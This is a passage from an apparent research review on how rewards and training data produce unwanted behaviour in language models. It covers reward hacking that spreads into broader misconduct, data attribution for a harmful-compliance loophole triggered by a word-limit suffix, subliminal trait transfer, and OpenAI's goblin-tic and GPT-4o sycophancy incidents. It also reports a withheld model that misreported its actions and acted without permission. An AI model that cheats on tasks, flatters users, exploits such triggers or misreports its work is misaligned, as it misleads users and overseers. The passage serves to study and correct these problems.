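Some effects did come from the opposing reward. Models that had learned to answer the disguised requests took harmful actions in a separate test 6 to 11 points more often than the matching controls. The controls are limited, though, because the bug-fixing control had only one run per model and its tasks differed from the exploitable ones in more than their loopholes.

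Khursheed and colleagues also removed the rule against harm and repeated the whole process. Models trained on all the rules had learned to answer harmful requests more slowly than the original GPT-OSS. After 60 steps, they gave harmful answers to 55% to 64% of the disguised requests, compared with 82% for the original. The model trained without the rule against harm gave them to 59%, so something else about the character training must have slowed the learning.

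### Seeds, cost and small models

The random seed can change a trained policy considerably, just as it can change a reward model. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 7B twice with the same documents and tasks. The model from one run framed a colleague in 65% of trials, and the model from the other did so in 39%. If a researcher had also changed the prompt between these runs, they could easily have attributed the difference to the prompt.

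More runs reduce the uncertainty, but slowly. If all five runs show a behaviour, up to 45% of such runs could still lack it, at the usual 95% confidence level. If twelve out of twelve show it, the limit is 22%, and getting the limit below 5% takes 59 out of 59.

Few developers can afford to train a large model 59 times. Researchers therefore use smaller models, short runs or adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model and trained while its original weights stay fixed. Khursheed and colleagues used adapters on a 20-billion-parameter model, and they don't claim that their results hold for much larger ones.

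Small models can be poor substitutes for large ones. Paulo and colleagues trained models on each filtered version of their data with twelve seeds, and found that the examples causing the most misconduct differ between model families and sizes. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared pretrained models that differed only in seed. Late in training, the larger models' predictions became more alike again, but the smallest models' predictions never did. An experiment on a small model could therefore exaggerate how much the seed matters in larger ones.

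### Ingredients that interact

Changing one ingredient at a time works best when its effect doesn't depend on the others. Jose and Stastny found a case where it did. They moved a message that had worked in the prompt, that cheating is compatible with good behaviour, into about 56,000 training documents. The model came to endorse the message, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents. The four runs with documents scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misconduct, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs without them. One of the inoculation prompts also became unreliable on the model trained with documents.

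The starting model and the training method also seem to interact. Yudelson and Ivanov's two models became broadly misaligned when they copied bad examples, but not when they discovered cheating through reinforcement learning. Llama 3.3 70B showed roughly the opposite pattern. It did not consistently misbehave after fine-tuning on insecure code in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, but it did after Jose and Stastny's reinforcement learning. The studies used different tests, so the comparison is rough, but none of these models is simply prone or immune to emergent misalignment.

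One possible explanation, from Yudelson and Ivanov, is that documents or prompts describing cheating may teach the model to treat it as a single trait, which it already associates with malice, whereas a model that discovers tricks for itself may learn only the tricks. To test this, a researcher could train the same model on the same tasks with and without the documents, and with and without hints in the prompt. That takes four conditions, or twenty runs at five seeds per condition. Testing every combination of ten ingredients with two settings each would take 1,024 conditions, so in practice researchers can test only the combinations they have some reason to suspect.

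## Tracing a behaviour to training examples

A preference dataset can contain hundreds of thousands of pairs, too many to test each one by retraining the model. Researchers can instead use data attribution to estimate how much each example contributes to a behaviour. They then remove or alter the examples with the highest estimates and retrain the model to see whether the behaviour becomes rarer. They also need a run with the same number of randomly chosen examples removed, because training on less data can weaken a behaviour by itself.

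### Harmful requests with a word limit

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026), of the interpretability company Goodfire, studied a harmful behaviour that had arisen by accident in Olmo 2 7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO, it still refused the plain request but complied in 95% of attempts when the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)".

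They first turned this change into numbers. When a language model processes a text, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers found 150 harmful requests that only the DPO model answered, and only with a formatting condition attached. For each request, they ran the DPO model's harmful answer and the pre-DPO model's refusal through the pre-DPO model, averaged the activations over each response, and subtracted the refusal's average from the harmful answer's. The average of the 150 differences is a vector that represents the behaviour. To test the vector, they added it to the pre-DPO model's activations. The model then complied much more often with harmful requests that had a condition attached, but hardly more often with those that didn't.

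Next, they computed a similar vector for every preference pair by subtracting the losing answer's activations from the winning answer's. A pair's score is the cosine similarity between its vector and the behaviour vector, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In the highest-scoring pairs, the winning answer typically complied with a harmful or explicit request that the losing answer refused. One request was for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. The lowest-scoring pairs showed the opposite pattern; in one, the winning answer declined to write a sarcastic critique of a children's TV show.

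Xiao and Aranguri then removed the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs out of 378,000 and repeated DPO from the same starting model. On 120 prompts of this kind from real users, harmful answers fell by 63%. Removing pairs chosen by a language model or a gradient-based method had less effect, although both methods did better than the vector when the team removed the fewest pairs. Swapping the winning and losing labels on the 30,000 pairs reduced harmful answers by 78% but made the model slightly worse at mathematics. Removing the pairs and swapping their labels both made the model refuse harmless requests slightly more often.

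Twenty language models wrote the answers in the dataset. Dropping every pair that included an answer from any of four models, chosen with a variant of the same score, reduced harmful answers by 84%. This change was much less targeted. If all 20 models had contributed equally, it would have removed about 37% of the pairs, compared with 8% in the first experiment.

The cause may be how the dataset was made. GPT-4o graded several answers to each prompt, and the answer with the highest grade became the winner. A grader that gives credit for obeying a word limit could easily grade a harmful 50-word answer above a refusal.

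### Ways of scoring an example

Gradient-based methods estimate how the model's weights would change if one example counted slightly more in training, and how that would change the behaviour. The classic version is the influence function:

influence of an example = −(gradient of the behaviour) × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the example's loss)

The gradients measure how the behaviour and the example's loss change as each weight increases. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the total training loss curves as the weights move. Suppose a model has only one weight. The behaviour rises by 2 per unit of weight, the example's loss falls by 3, and the curvature is 6. The influence is then −2 × (−3) / 6 = 1. If the curvature were 60, the influence would be 0.1, because moving the weight would raise the loss on the other examples more, so the example would shift the weight less.

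A real model has billions of weights, so researchers have to approximate H, often with EK-FAC. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* that the effect of one example is spread so thinly over these weights that the signal is noisy. They planted harmful examples in a fine-tuning set for Llama 2 7B and ranked all the examples by influence. Hardly any of the top ten were harmful when they used gradients with respect to the weights, but over 99% were when they used gradients with respect to the activations.

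Activation methods compare the model's internal representations directly. Xiao and Aranguri use one such method. They call their vector a probe, but the term usually means a small classifier trained on activations to recognise answers that show a behaviour. Researchers can then apply that classifier to every training example. The last option is to have a language model read each example and score it against a description of the behaviour. This needs no access to the trained model's internals, but it can cost more than the other methods. Scoring the Olmo 2 pairs cost about $500 with a language model, $320 with the gradient-based method and $30 with the vector.

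Influence functions usually measure a behaviour by the model's loss on one answer, which makes them sensitive to that answer's wording. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a misaligned model's advice on revenge, which also mentioned identity checks and free-speech laws. The standard method linked the answer to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. Kowal and colleagues replaced the answer with a vector for "evil" in the model's activations, so the score estimates how much each training example strengthens that concept. Their method instead picked out examples about conspiracy theories, crime and historical oppression.

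If we ignore the curvature and the way activations depend on the weights, this calculation reduces to something close to an activation method. The simplest version took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, and the full version took 1,170. In tests on datasets where half the examples were harmful, the full version removed misalignment more reliably. The simplest version sometimes failed completely when the harmful examples were maths solutions with mistakes, which don't look evil.

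The version that needs less computation did best on a real dataset of conversations written by volunteers. Training Qwen2-7B on the English part raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of examples that this version rated safest gave the same instruction score and an evil score of 0.8. The extra harmfulness was therefore unnecessary for that level of skill. Training on less data may explain some of the lower evil score, since harmfulness generally rose with the amount of data.

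### Behaviours that survived filtering

Rosser and Lee (2026) reported very different results in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. They took Olmo 3 7B before supervised fine-tuning and trained adapters on about 25,000 examples, 1% of the fine-tuning data for the model's reasoning version. They tested seven behaviours with 100 questions each: bold text and other formatting, telling users that their feelings are valid, presenting both sides, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, leaning towards the Chinese government's positions, and refusing harmful requests.

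For each behaviour, they scored the examples with methods from all four families, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. This mostly worked no better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", so even the 10% filter removed about fifty times as many examples as contained one. The model still used such phrases as much as before. Filtering with one probe seemed to reduce the use of ethical frameworks, but that training run had gone badly, and the model behaved like the starting model in every other test too.

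Refusal was the exception. Filtering made it rarer, and a model trained only on coding problems refused no more often than the starting model. Refusals returned when Rosser and Lee trained on the coding problems plus the examples their methods had linked most strongly to refusal.

Training on coding problems alone produced all the other behaviours, though bold text and validation of feelings were weaker than after full training. In another experiment, Rosser and Lee deleted bold markup from the training data, but the share of answers with bold text did not fall.

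The scoring methods might not work, so Rosser and Lee also tested them on a case with a known cause. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations, which made it broadly misaligned. They then tried different ways of choosing 6,000 examples to remove.

| How the examples were chosen | Financial examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
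| None removed | 6,000 | 18.72% |
| At random | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Activation similarity | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| Language model as judge | 163 | 0% |

The methods can therefore work when the cause is a large block of similar examples, but such a block is much easier to find than whatever makes a model use bold text. Even in this case, removing a random half of the bad examples left about three quarters of the misalignment, so a filter that finds only some of the responsible examples may have little effect.

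Paulo and colleagues measured this redundancy on a dataset consisting entirely of bad career advice. Removing the 20% of examples estimated to be most influential reduced misaligned answers from 45% to 40%, while removing a random 20% barely changed the rate. Removing the 20% estimated to be least influential raised it to almost 55%. The influence scores were evidently informative, but the effects were small because the examples were interchangeable. Training on a random 5% of the dataset, roughly 300 examples, produced about as much misalignment as training on all of it.

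Their results also show that checking whether a method finds the "bad" examples isn't enough, because only retraining shows which examples matter. In a mixture of good and bad advice, a safety classifier identified the bad advice almost perfectly. EK-FAC identified it less well, but filtering with EK-FAC reduced misalignment at least as much as filtering with the classifier. In Rosser and Lee's test, filtering with EK-FAC left fewer financial examples than filtering with activation similarity, but twice as much misalignment.

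### Diffuse signals or an existing persona

Rosser and Lee consider two explanations for the behaviours that survived. Fine-tuning may teach them through faint signals spread over nearly all the data. Alternatively, the starting model may already contain one or more assistant personas, which are characters with typical habits, and any training on assistant-like answers may bring them out. A model that learns to answer coding problems as an assistant would then also present both sides of a political question, because both habits belong to the same persona.

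Rosser and Lee favour the persona explanation for Olmo 3. Before supervised fine-tuning, the model had already gone through a "mid-training" stage of 100 billion tokens that included maths, code and instruction-following, with some of the same material as the fine-tuning data. At that point, it gave usable assistant answers only 14.5% of the time. When Rosser and Lee counted only those answers, or started the model's reasoning with "Okay", it behaved more like the fine-tuned model in all seven tests. The difference disappeared for some behaviours, but clear gaps remained for bold text, refusal and validation of feelings, so fine-tuning probably taught some of those.

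If mid-training created the persona, filtering should work better on a model that skipped it. Rosser and Lee tested this for two behaviours, and filtering worked somewhat better, especially for validation of feelings. Training on coding problems alone also reproduced the assistant's habits less fully. These results support the persona explanation, but the measurements are rough. Even the fine-tuned model in the main experiment gave usable answers only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published Olmo 3. A model could therefore score lower on a behaviour because it is a worse assistant overall.

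There is also good evidence that data can carry diffuse signals. In experiments on "subliminal learning", a model with a hidden preference writes training examples about something else, and a second model trained on those examples picks up the preference. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports this for favourite animals in eight different tasks, though the effect was uneven. In the summarisation task, a preference for whales passed on almost every time and a preference for giraffes never did. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) studied datasets from which language models couldn't reliably filter out the bias, even when told what it was. Simple statistical representations of the text could still reveal the bias, so the signal was in the wording of the dataset as a whole.

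Google's Gemini models seem to have inherited some traits from their fine-tuning data. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* (2026) found that versions with only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning scored much like the finished models on safety tests. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?* (2026), by the same team, reports that filtering the fine-tuning data often works poorly. Its examples are traits that other models lack, including negative emotion and confusion about the date. The team's *Open distillation of hereditary traits* reports that a student model can pick up such traits from the teacher model that wrote its training answers, even after researchers remove every example that mentions the traits. A persona common to all assistants wouldn't explain these traits, since they are specific to the teacher.

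Changing the teacher would help separate the two explanations. Researchers could keep Rosser and Lee's prompts and starting model but have a different model write the answers. The behaviours should appear again if they come from an existing persona, but change if they come from faint traces of the teacher. Both explanations could be partly right, since a teacher's style might determine which persona the training brings out.

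### Why failed filtering does not establish entailment

Even if a behaviour survives every attempt to filter it out of the training data, that doesn't show that it follows from the training objective. A different model might still perform well without the behaviour.

In the coding-only run, as with the models trained on insecure code, the loss depended only on the answers to coding problems, so a model could do equally well without ever telling anyone that their feelings are valid. The behaviour appeared anyway, so it must have come from something other than the objective's requirements, such as the starting model or the way training generalises. The same argument applies if a diffuse signal caused the behaviour, provided that some model could fit the coding answers without picking up the teacher's other habits.

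Successful filtering changes the objective, so Xiao and Aranguri's filtered model is a counterexample for the original objective only if it still does nearly as well on the original pairs. The removed pairs made up 8% of the dataset. If the filtered model ranks all of them wrongly and does as well as before on the rest, it loses at most 8 percentage points of accuracy. The original pairs would then not entail the behaviour at its old rate if we tolerate a 10-point loss, but they might if we tolerate only one point. The filtered model did about as well as the ordinary one on tests of maths and instruction-following, so the harmful answers were unnecessary for those skills.

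### Inspecting preference data before training

Attribution usually starts from an observed behaviour, but developers can also look for patterns in the data first and predict what a model will learn. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues did this with the preference data for Olmo 3 in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026). They cite *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025) by Movva and colleagues as earlier work on describing datasets this way. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models that act as judges. It uses 32 readable features of the difference between two answers to explain which one the judges prefer.

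Bhalla and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into many features, each of which tends to correspond to a recognisable concept. They grouped related features and sorted the preference pairs by topic. For each topic, they measured how much more active each group of features was in the winning answers than in the losing ones, and compared this difference with the difference in the rest of the dataset. They needed this baseline because winning answers tend to be longer and so activate more features of every kind.

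They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on these pairs with DPO and compared its answers before and after. The predictions explained about 90% of the variation in how much each group of features changed. For predictions about particular kinds of prompt, the figure was 58%. The test prompts came from the same dataset, so predicting behaviour on new prompts might be harder.

The inspection also found pairs that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, much like those in the Olmo 2 data, and the trained model did become easier to misuse. Other pairs rewarded agreeing with users' speculative physics or filling answers on sensitive topics with links. A text search can find a habit that shows up in specific words, such as frequent use of certain creature words, but people are unlikely to think of searching for flattery about physics.

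Bhalla and colleagues also reduced bold text, which Rosser and Lee could not. They removed the tokens that a classifier linked to a style, or subtracted a score for the style from the reward. The best versions brought formatting roughly back to its level before DPO, generally with little loss on benchmarks. The two results are compatible, since Bhalla and colleagues removed formatting that DPO had added, whereas Rosser and Lee may have been trying to remove a habit that the starting model already had. However, targeting one style often reduced others too, such as emoji and tables.

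They had less success with behaviours specific to certain prompts. Of the four they tried to prevent, only the invented links became reliably rarer. DPO still strengthened another, a tendency to write fan fiction on questionable themes, even after they had filtered out the matching preference pairs. They found a much larger group of such stories in the data from the earlier supervised fine-tuning stage.

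## Evidence from deployed models

Nobody outside OpenAI can filter ChatGPT's training data or retrain the model without one of its rewards. For commercial models like this, the public evidence comes mostly from release histories, which show how behaviour changed between versions, and incident reports, in which developers explain what went wrong. OpenAI has published reports on two incidents, and in both it links an unwanted behaviour to a reward it had added.

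### Goblins in ChatGPT

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the company's investigation. The company checked for verbal tics, including "goblin" and "gremlin" at the request of a safety researcher who had noticed those words a few times. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

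This is only a correlation between a release and a habit. GPT-5.1 differed from the previous model in many ways, and users may have been asking about different things. OpenAI gives no absolute rates, so the rise could have been from 4 mentions per 100,000 answers to 11. Some outside evidence suggests that the habit was real, however. An outside tester's post, *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, quotes Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, as finding that creature words were becoming more common in its own traffic.

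OpenAI acknowledges that the habit may be older than GPT-5.1. The blogger Ace Linguist (2026) found "gremlin" in a chat with GPT-4o from November 2024. One person's chats can't show how often GPT-4o used the word, but they suggest that later training strengthened an existing habit.

The words became more common again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and one option, "Nerdy", used a system prompt with instructions to be a playful, nerdy mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. This is still a correlation, since the prompt includes an instruction to be playful and people who choose a nerdy assistant may talk about fantasy more often, but it gave OpenAI a lead to investigate.

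OpenAI then tested the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality by comparing its scores for different answers to the same task during reinforcement learning. Answers with either "goblin" or "gremlin" scored higher on average than answers without them in 76.2% of the datasets, but OpenAI doesn't report how much higher.

Comparing answers to the same task rules out differences between tasks, but the answers that used the word "goblin" may also have been more playful in general, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word and scoring the answer again would isolate the effect of the word, though comparing the original answers may better predict what training will do.

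### How the goblins spread

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the mentions of goblins appeared without that prompt. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions. For example, if they had risen from 2% to 6% with the prompt, they might have risen from 0.02% to 0.06% without it. We would expect this if the Nerdy reward had made the words more likely everywhere, but some other reward or data in the same run could also have raised both rates. Ruling that out would require a control run without the Nerdy reward.

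OpenAI suggests that training on the model's own answers then made the tic more common. Some answers the model writes during reinforcement learning later become examples for supervised fine-tuning, so a rewarded tic can enter the next model's training data. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing goblins and gremlins, and further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other tics. The search shows that the words were in the data, but not how much those examples contributed to the tic.

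An outside experiment suggests that such a habit doesn't always spread. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned small open models on answers that mentioned goblins, always with the same system prompt. When the prompt gave the model an unusual persona, the habit mostly stayed with that prompt. On average, the models mentioned goblins in 63.8% of answers with the training prompt and 0.4% with other prompts. One of the tested prompts, the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, gave a similarly narrow result.

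The outcome changed when the models had first learned the habit without any system prompt. After that stage alone, goblins appeared in 46.4% of answers under the other prompts. Further training with a persona prompt raised the figure to 68.0%, though none of the new examples used those other prompts. If this carries over to ChatGPT, the Nerdy reward would have spread goblins more easily because the default model already used such words a little, and reusing its answers would have contributed to the spread. The comparison is loose because these models learned the habit by imitation, whereas OpenAI's model learned it from a reward.

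Zhao and colleagues also found a way to limit the spread. They trained Qwen3-4B to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", and added a KL penalty for changing its answers when there was no system prompt. Mentions under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose from 56.0% to 61.0%. A model can therefore learn a habit for one setting without using it everywhere. The Nerdy reward didn't require goblins elsewhere, because it never scored answers given without the Nerdy prompt.

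### Retiring the personality

In mid-March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. This comes close to an intervention, but it changed only the prompt, not the model, which had already been through the Nerdy training. Since Nerdy answers contained two thirds of the mentions of goblins, removing the prompt could have produced a large fall whatever had originally caused the habit.

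GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it used words like "goblin" more than GPT-5.4 did, so the Nerdy prompt can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI attributes the habit to rewards and reused data. It had begun training GPT-5.5 before it reached that conclusion, so the increase fits its account. The increase would also fit any other cause that the two models' training had in common.

OpenAI resorted to an instruction for Codex, its coding tool. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the prompt for GPT-5.5 twice told the model never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". People found the instruction on GitHub, a site for sharing code, before OpenAI explained it.

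*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* then tried to reproduce the habit with short questions. When asked ten times for a favourite word starting with "g" and ending with "n", GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" eight times and GPT-5.5 never did. The tester took these results as evidence against RLHF as the cause, before OpenAI published its findings about the reward. Users had been seeing the goblins in metaphors, which one-word answers leave no room for.

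OpenAI has since removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered those words out of its training data. A model trained after these changes would be a much better test than retiring the personality was, but OpenAI's account includes no results from one. Even if the mentions of goblins disappeared, we wouldn't know which change was responsible.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. In a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe a user who jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" and was told the idea had potential. The model also validated people's doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm,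 and the next day it began restoring an earlier version.

OpenAI published two explanations within days. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and mentions no other cause. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is more detailed and more cautious. It says the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. The only new reward signal the post names came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

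According to OpenAI's "early assessment", each change had looked good individually, but together they may have made the model more sycophantic. The company believes the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A hypothetical example shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal takes 0.3 points off a flattering answer, the thumbs signal adds 0.5, and training uses a weighted average of the two. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 20%, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.14. At 50%, flattery raises it by 0.10. The effect changes sign at 37.5%, so a moderate change in the weights can switch training from discouraging flattery to encouraging it, even if neither signal changes.

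The two accounts also seem to differ on whether using ratings was new. The first describes ratings as a normal part of teaching the models, while the second calls the signal "additional". The programmer Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI was apparently using the ratings this way for the first time, after collecting them for a couple of years. Both could be accurate if OpenAI had previously used ratings for something else, such as choosing between finished versions of a model.

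### What the tests before release missed

OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, but none of the tests it required before release measured sycophancy. It also ran A/B tests, which compare the reactions of a small group of users trying the new version with those of other users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the winning version, known internally as HH, was popular with users, who were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate people. OpenAI acknowledges that some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, and says it released the update anyway because users liked it.

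If OpenAI assigned users to versions at random, the A/B test is the best experiment in the episode. It shows that HH as a whole pleased users more in the short run, but not that they liked it for its flattery, because HH also differed from the old version in other ways.

### How far the ratings were to blame

The rollback undid the whole update, so it could show that some part of the update had made the flattery worse, but not whether that part was the ratings, the memory feature or the fresher data. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The company had also changed the system prompt the day before the rollback, so an improvement on the Monday could have come from either change.

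The newspaper investigation offers somewhat stronger support for the view that the ratings were the cause. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's teams examined what went into HH and concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The article doesn't describe how the teams tested this.

It also reports that the version OpenAI restored, called GG, dated from late March and was among the updates that chief executive Sam Altman had described as too sycophantic. If the thumbs reward was new in April, it can't have caused the flattery in March. The reward may well have made an existing problem worse, but something else must have contributed. Later accounts tend to omit these complications. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), for instance, says that OpenAI attributed the problem to the new reward signal, and doesn't mention the other changes.

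OpenAI may have been able to settle the question without training anything new. It had made many versions of the update with slightly different recipes, and it says it often tests adjustments separately before combining them. If it kept those versions, it could have tested each for sycophancy and compared the versions trained with the thumbs reward to those trained without it. OpenAI does not report doing this in either of its accounts.

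### Two rewards with different aims

Both incidents involve one added reward, but they need different fixes. The Nerdy reward was meant to encourage a playful style, and a model can be playful in many ways without mentioning goblins. The creature words are therefore probably incidental to that aim. They may be incidental even to the reward as OpenAI built it, if other playful answers score just as well. A developer could correct the reward so that it no longer favours goblins and still keep the personality.

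Thumbs ratings measure something much closer to what OpenAI wanted, since its second account of the incident lists whether users like the answers as one factor in its rewards. If users give more thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, some sycophancy may follow from maximising thumbs-up, and OpenAI could remove it only by accepting fewer thumbs-up or relying more on other signals. After the incident, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which changes the objective.

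Flattery does not, however, follow from OpenAI's written target, the Model Spec, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. But neither account shows that high ratings require flattery. OpenAI says only that user feedback can "sometimes favor more agreeable responses", and a less flattering version might have pleased users nearly as much.

### What comparisons between releases can show

Comparing two releases is more informative when they have more in common. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, which has the same pretrained weights but newer post-training. Sycophancy fell roughly tenfold, so pretraining hadn't made the higher rate unavoidable. By contrast, Zephyr 7B, made from Mistral 7B with DPO, was 3.6 times as sycophantic as the original. These comparisons narrow the cause down to post-training but don't show which part of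 post-training is responsible.

Measurements can also be unstable. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested two models through OpenAI's API in October 2025 and compared the results with tests from around August. GPT-4o behaved about the same, but the results for GPT-5 completely reversed. A researcher who tests once before a release and once after it could easily mistake this kind of variation for an effect of the release. Retesting the old model alongside the new one would help.

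In both incidents, OpenAI was also reporting on itself. Its accounts are valuable because it has records nobody else can see, but it chooses what to publish and has an interest in describing problems as found and fixed. Outsiders may eventually be able to check more of these accounts. According to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026), 42 state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena in June 2026 demanding records on sycophancy, among other subjects.

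Release histories also leave out the models that companies decide not to release. Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that OpenAI dropped a release planned for October 2026. The model wasn't always honest about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without asking for permission. If companies hold back the models that behave worst, evidence from released models will understate how often training produces unwanted behaviours.

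## Sycophancy

Agreement with a user's false belief is the easiest kind of sycophancy to test, because the response can be compared with a correct answer. Whether training requires this agreement depends on what training rewards, which could be the approval of the user who holds the belief, the preference of a rater who compares two answers, or truthful help.

### What raters prefer

Much of the later work builds on experiments that Sharma and colleagues published in 2023. They analysed preference data released by Anthropic and found that, with truthfulness and other qualities held constant, raters were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's beliefs. Raters also favoured truthful answers. When asked to choose between answers about common misconceptions, people sometimes preferred a convincing answer that endorsed the misconception to a correct one. The team also used the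 preference model behind Claude 2 to pick the best of several answers. This made feedback on users' work more flattering but reduced other kinds of sycophancy.

Raters evidently have some taste for agreement, but also a taste for truth. Shapira and colleagues work out when the first is strong enough to affect the reward. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and pair an answer that agrees with it with an answer that corrects it. Let P be the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing answer. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

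log(P / (1 − P)) = reward of the agreeing answer − reward of the correcting answer

The left-hand side is the log-odds of preferring agreement. Averaging both sides over pairs of answers from the starting model gives

average log-odds = average reward of agreeing answers − average reward of correcting answers

If the raters' choices fit the model, a well-trained reward model therefore favours agreement on average exactly when the average log-odds are positive.

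A majority of votes for agreement doesn't guarantee that agreeing answers get a higher average reward. Suppose that raters compare each of ten agreeing answers with one correction. Nine are tactful, and raters prefer each of them to the correction 60% of the time, which gives log-odds of 0.41. The tenth is absurd, and raters prefer it only 1% of the time, which gives −4.60. Agreement gets the majority in nine of the ten pairings and 54% of all the votes, but the average log-odds are −0.09, so the correction's reward is slightly higher than the average for the agreeing answers.

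Even so, training could make this model more sycophantic, because the best policy depends on the average of exp(r/τ) rather than the average reward. If the starting model agrees half the time, the best policy at τ = 1 agrees 57% of the time. It almost never gives the absurd answer, and it gives the tactful answers more often than the starting model does.

Real raters' choices never fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. Shapira and colleagues prove that the reward still favours agreement if the average log-odds of raters preferring agreement exceed a margin that depends on how poorly the model fits. For example, if all the true and predicted probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, and the predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average, the margin is 0.22. A uniform 56% preference for agreement would exceed it.

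### How often reward models favour agreement

To measure this in real reward models, the team took factual questions from benchmarks such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA and added pressure from the user. In some prompts, the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, and in others, the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, a language model then wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and public reward models scored all 128.

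The agreeing answers had a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

Shapira and colleagues then tested whether these gaps predict behaviour. They split the prompts by whether agreeing with the false belief scored higher on average, and used best-of-N sampling with an instruction-tuned model. As N grew, the model agreed with more false beliefs on the prompts where agreement scored higher, and with fewer on the rest. They had measured the gaps on a different model's answers, so the prediction did not depend on one model's writing style.

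On most prompts, then, these reward models give truthful answers higher scores, so maximising their scores doesn't require agreeing with every false belief. The remaining prompts are harder to judge, because averages don't show how well the best correction scores. If one of the 64 corrections scored as high as the best agreeing answer, a policy could always give that correction and lose no reward, though a KL penalty would still count against it for moving so far from the starting model. The researchers had also told the model which side to take, and it might write different answers without that instruction.

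### The smallest correction

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the reward that stops training from increasing sycophancy. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/τ) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and m₀ the same average over its correcting answers. On prompts with a false belief, the developer subtracts a penalty from the reward of every agreeing answer:

penalty = τ × log(m₁ / m₀)

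If this is negative, the developer subtracts nothing. The resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary best policy among all policies that agree no more often than the starting model does.

In the earlier example of rare but high-scoring flattery, a tenth of the flattering answers score 1, the rest score 0, and every honest answer scores 0.5. At τ = 1, m₁ is 1.17 and m₀ is 1.65, so no penalty is necessary. At τ = 0.1, m₁ is about 2,200 and m₀ is about 148, so the penalty is 0.27. If half of the starting model's answers flatter, the penalty reduces flattery under the best policy from 94% to 50%. The corrected policy scores 0.07 below the best one on the original objective, while removing flattery completely would lower the score by 0.28.

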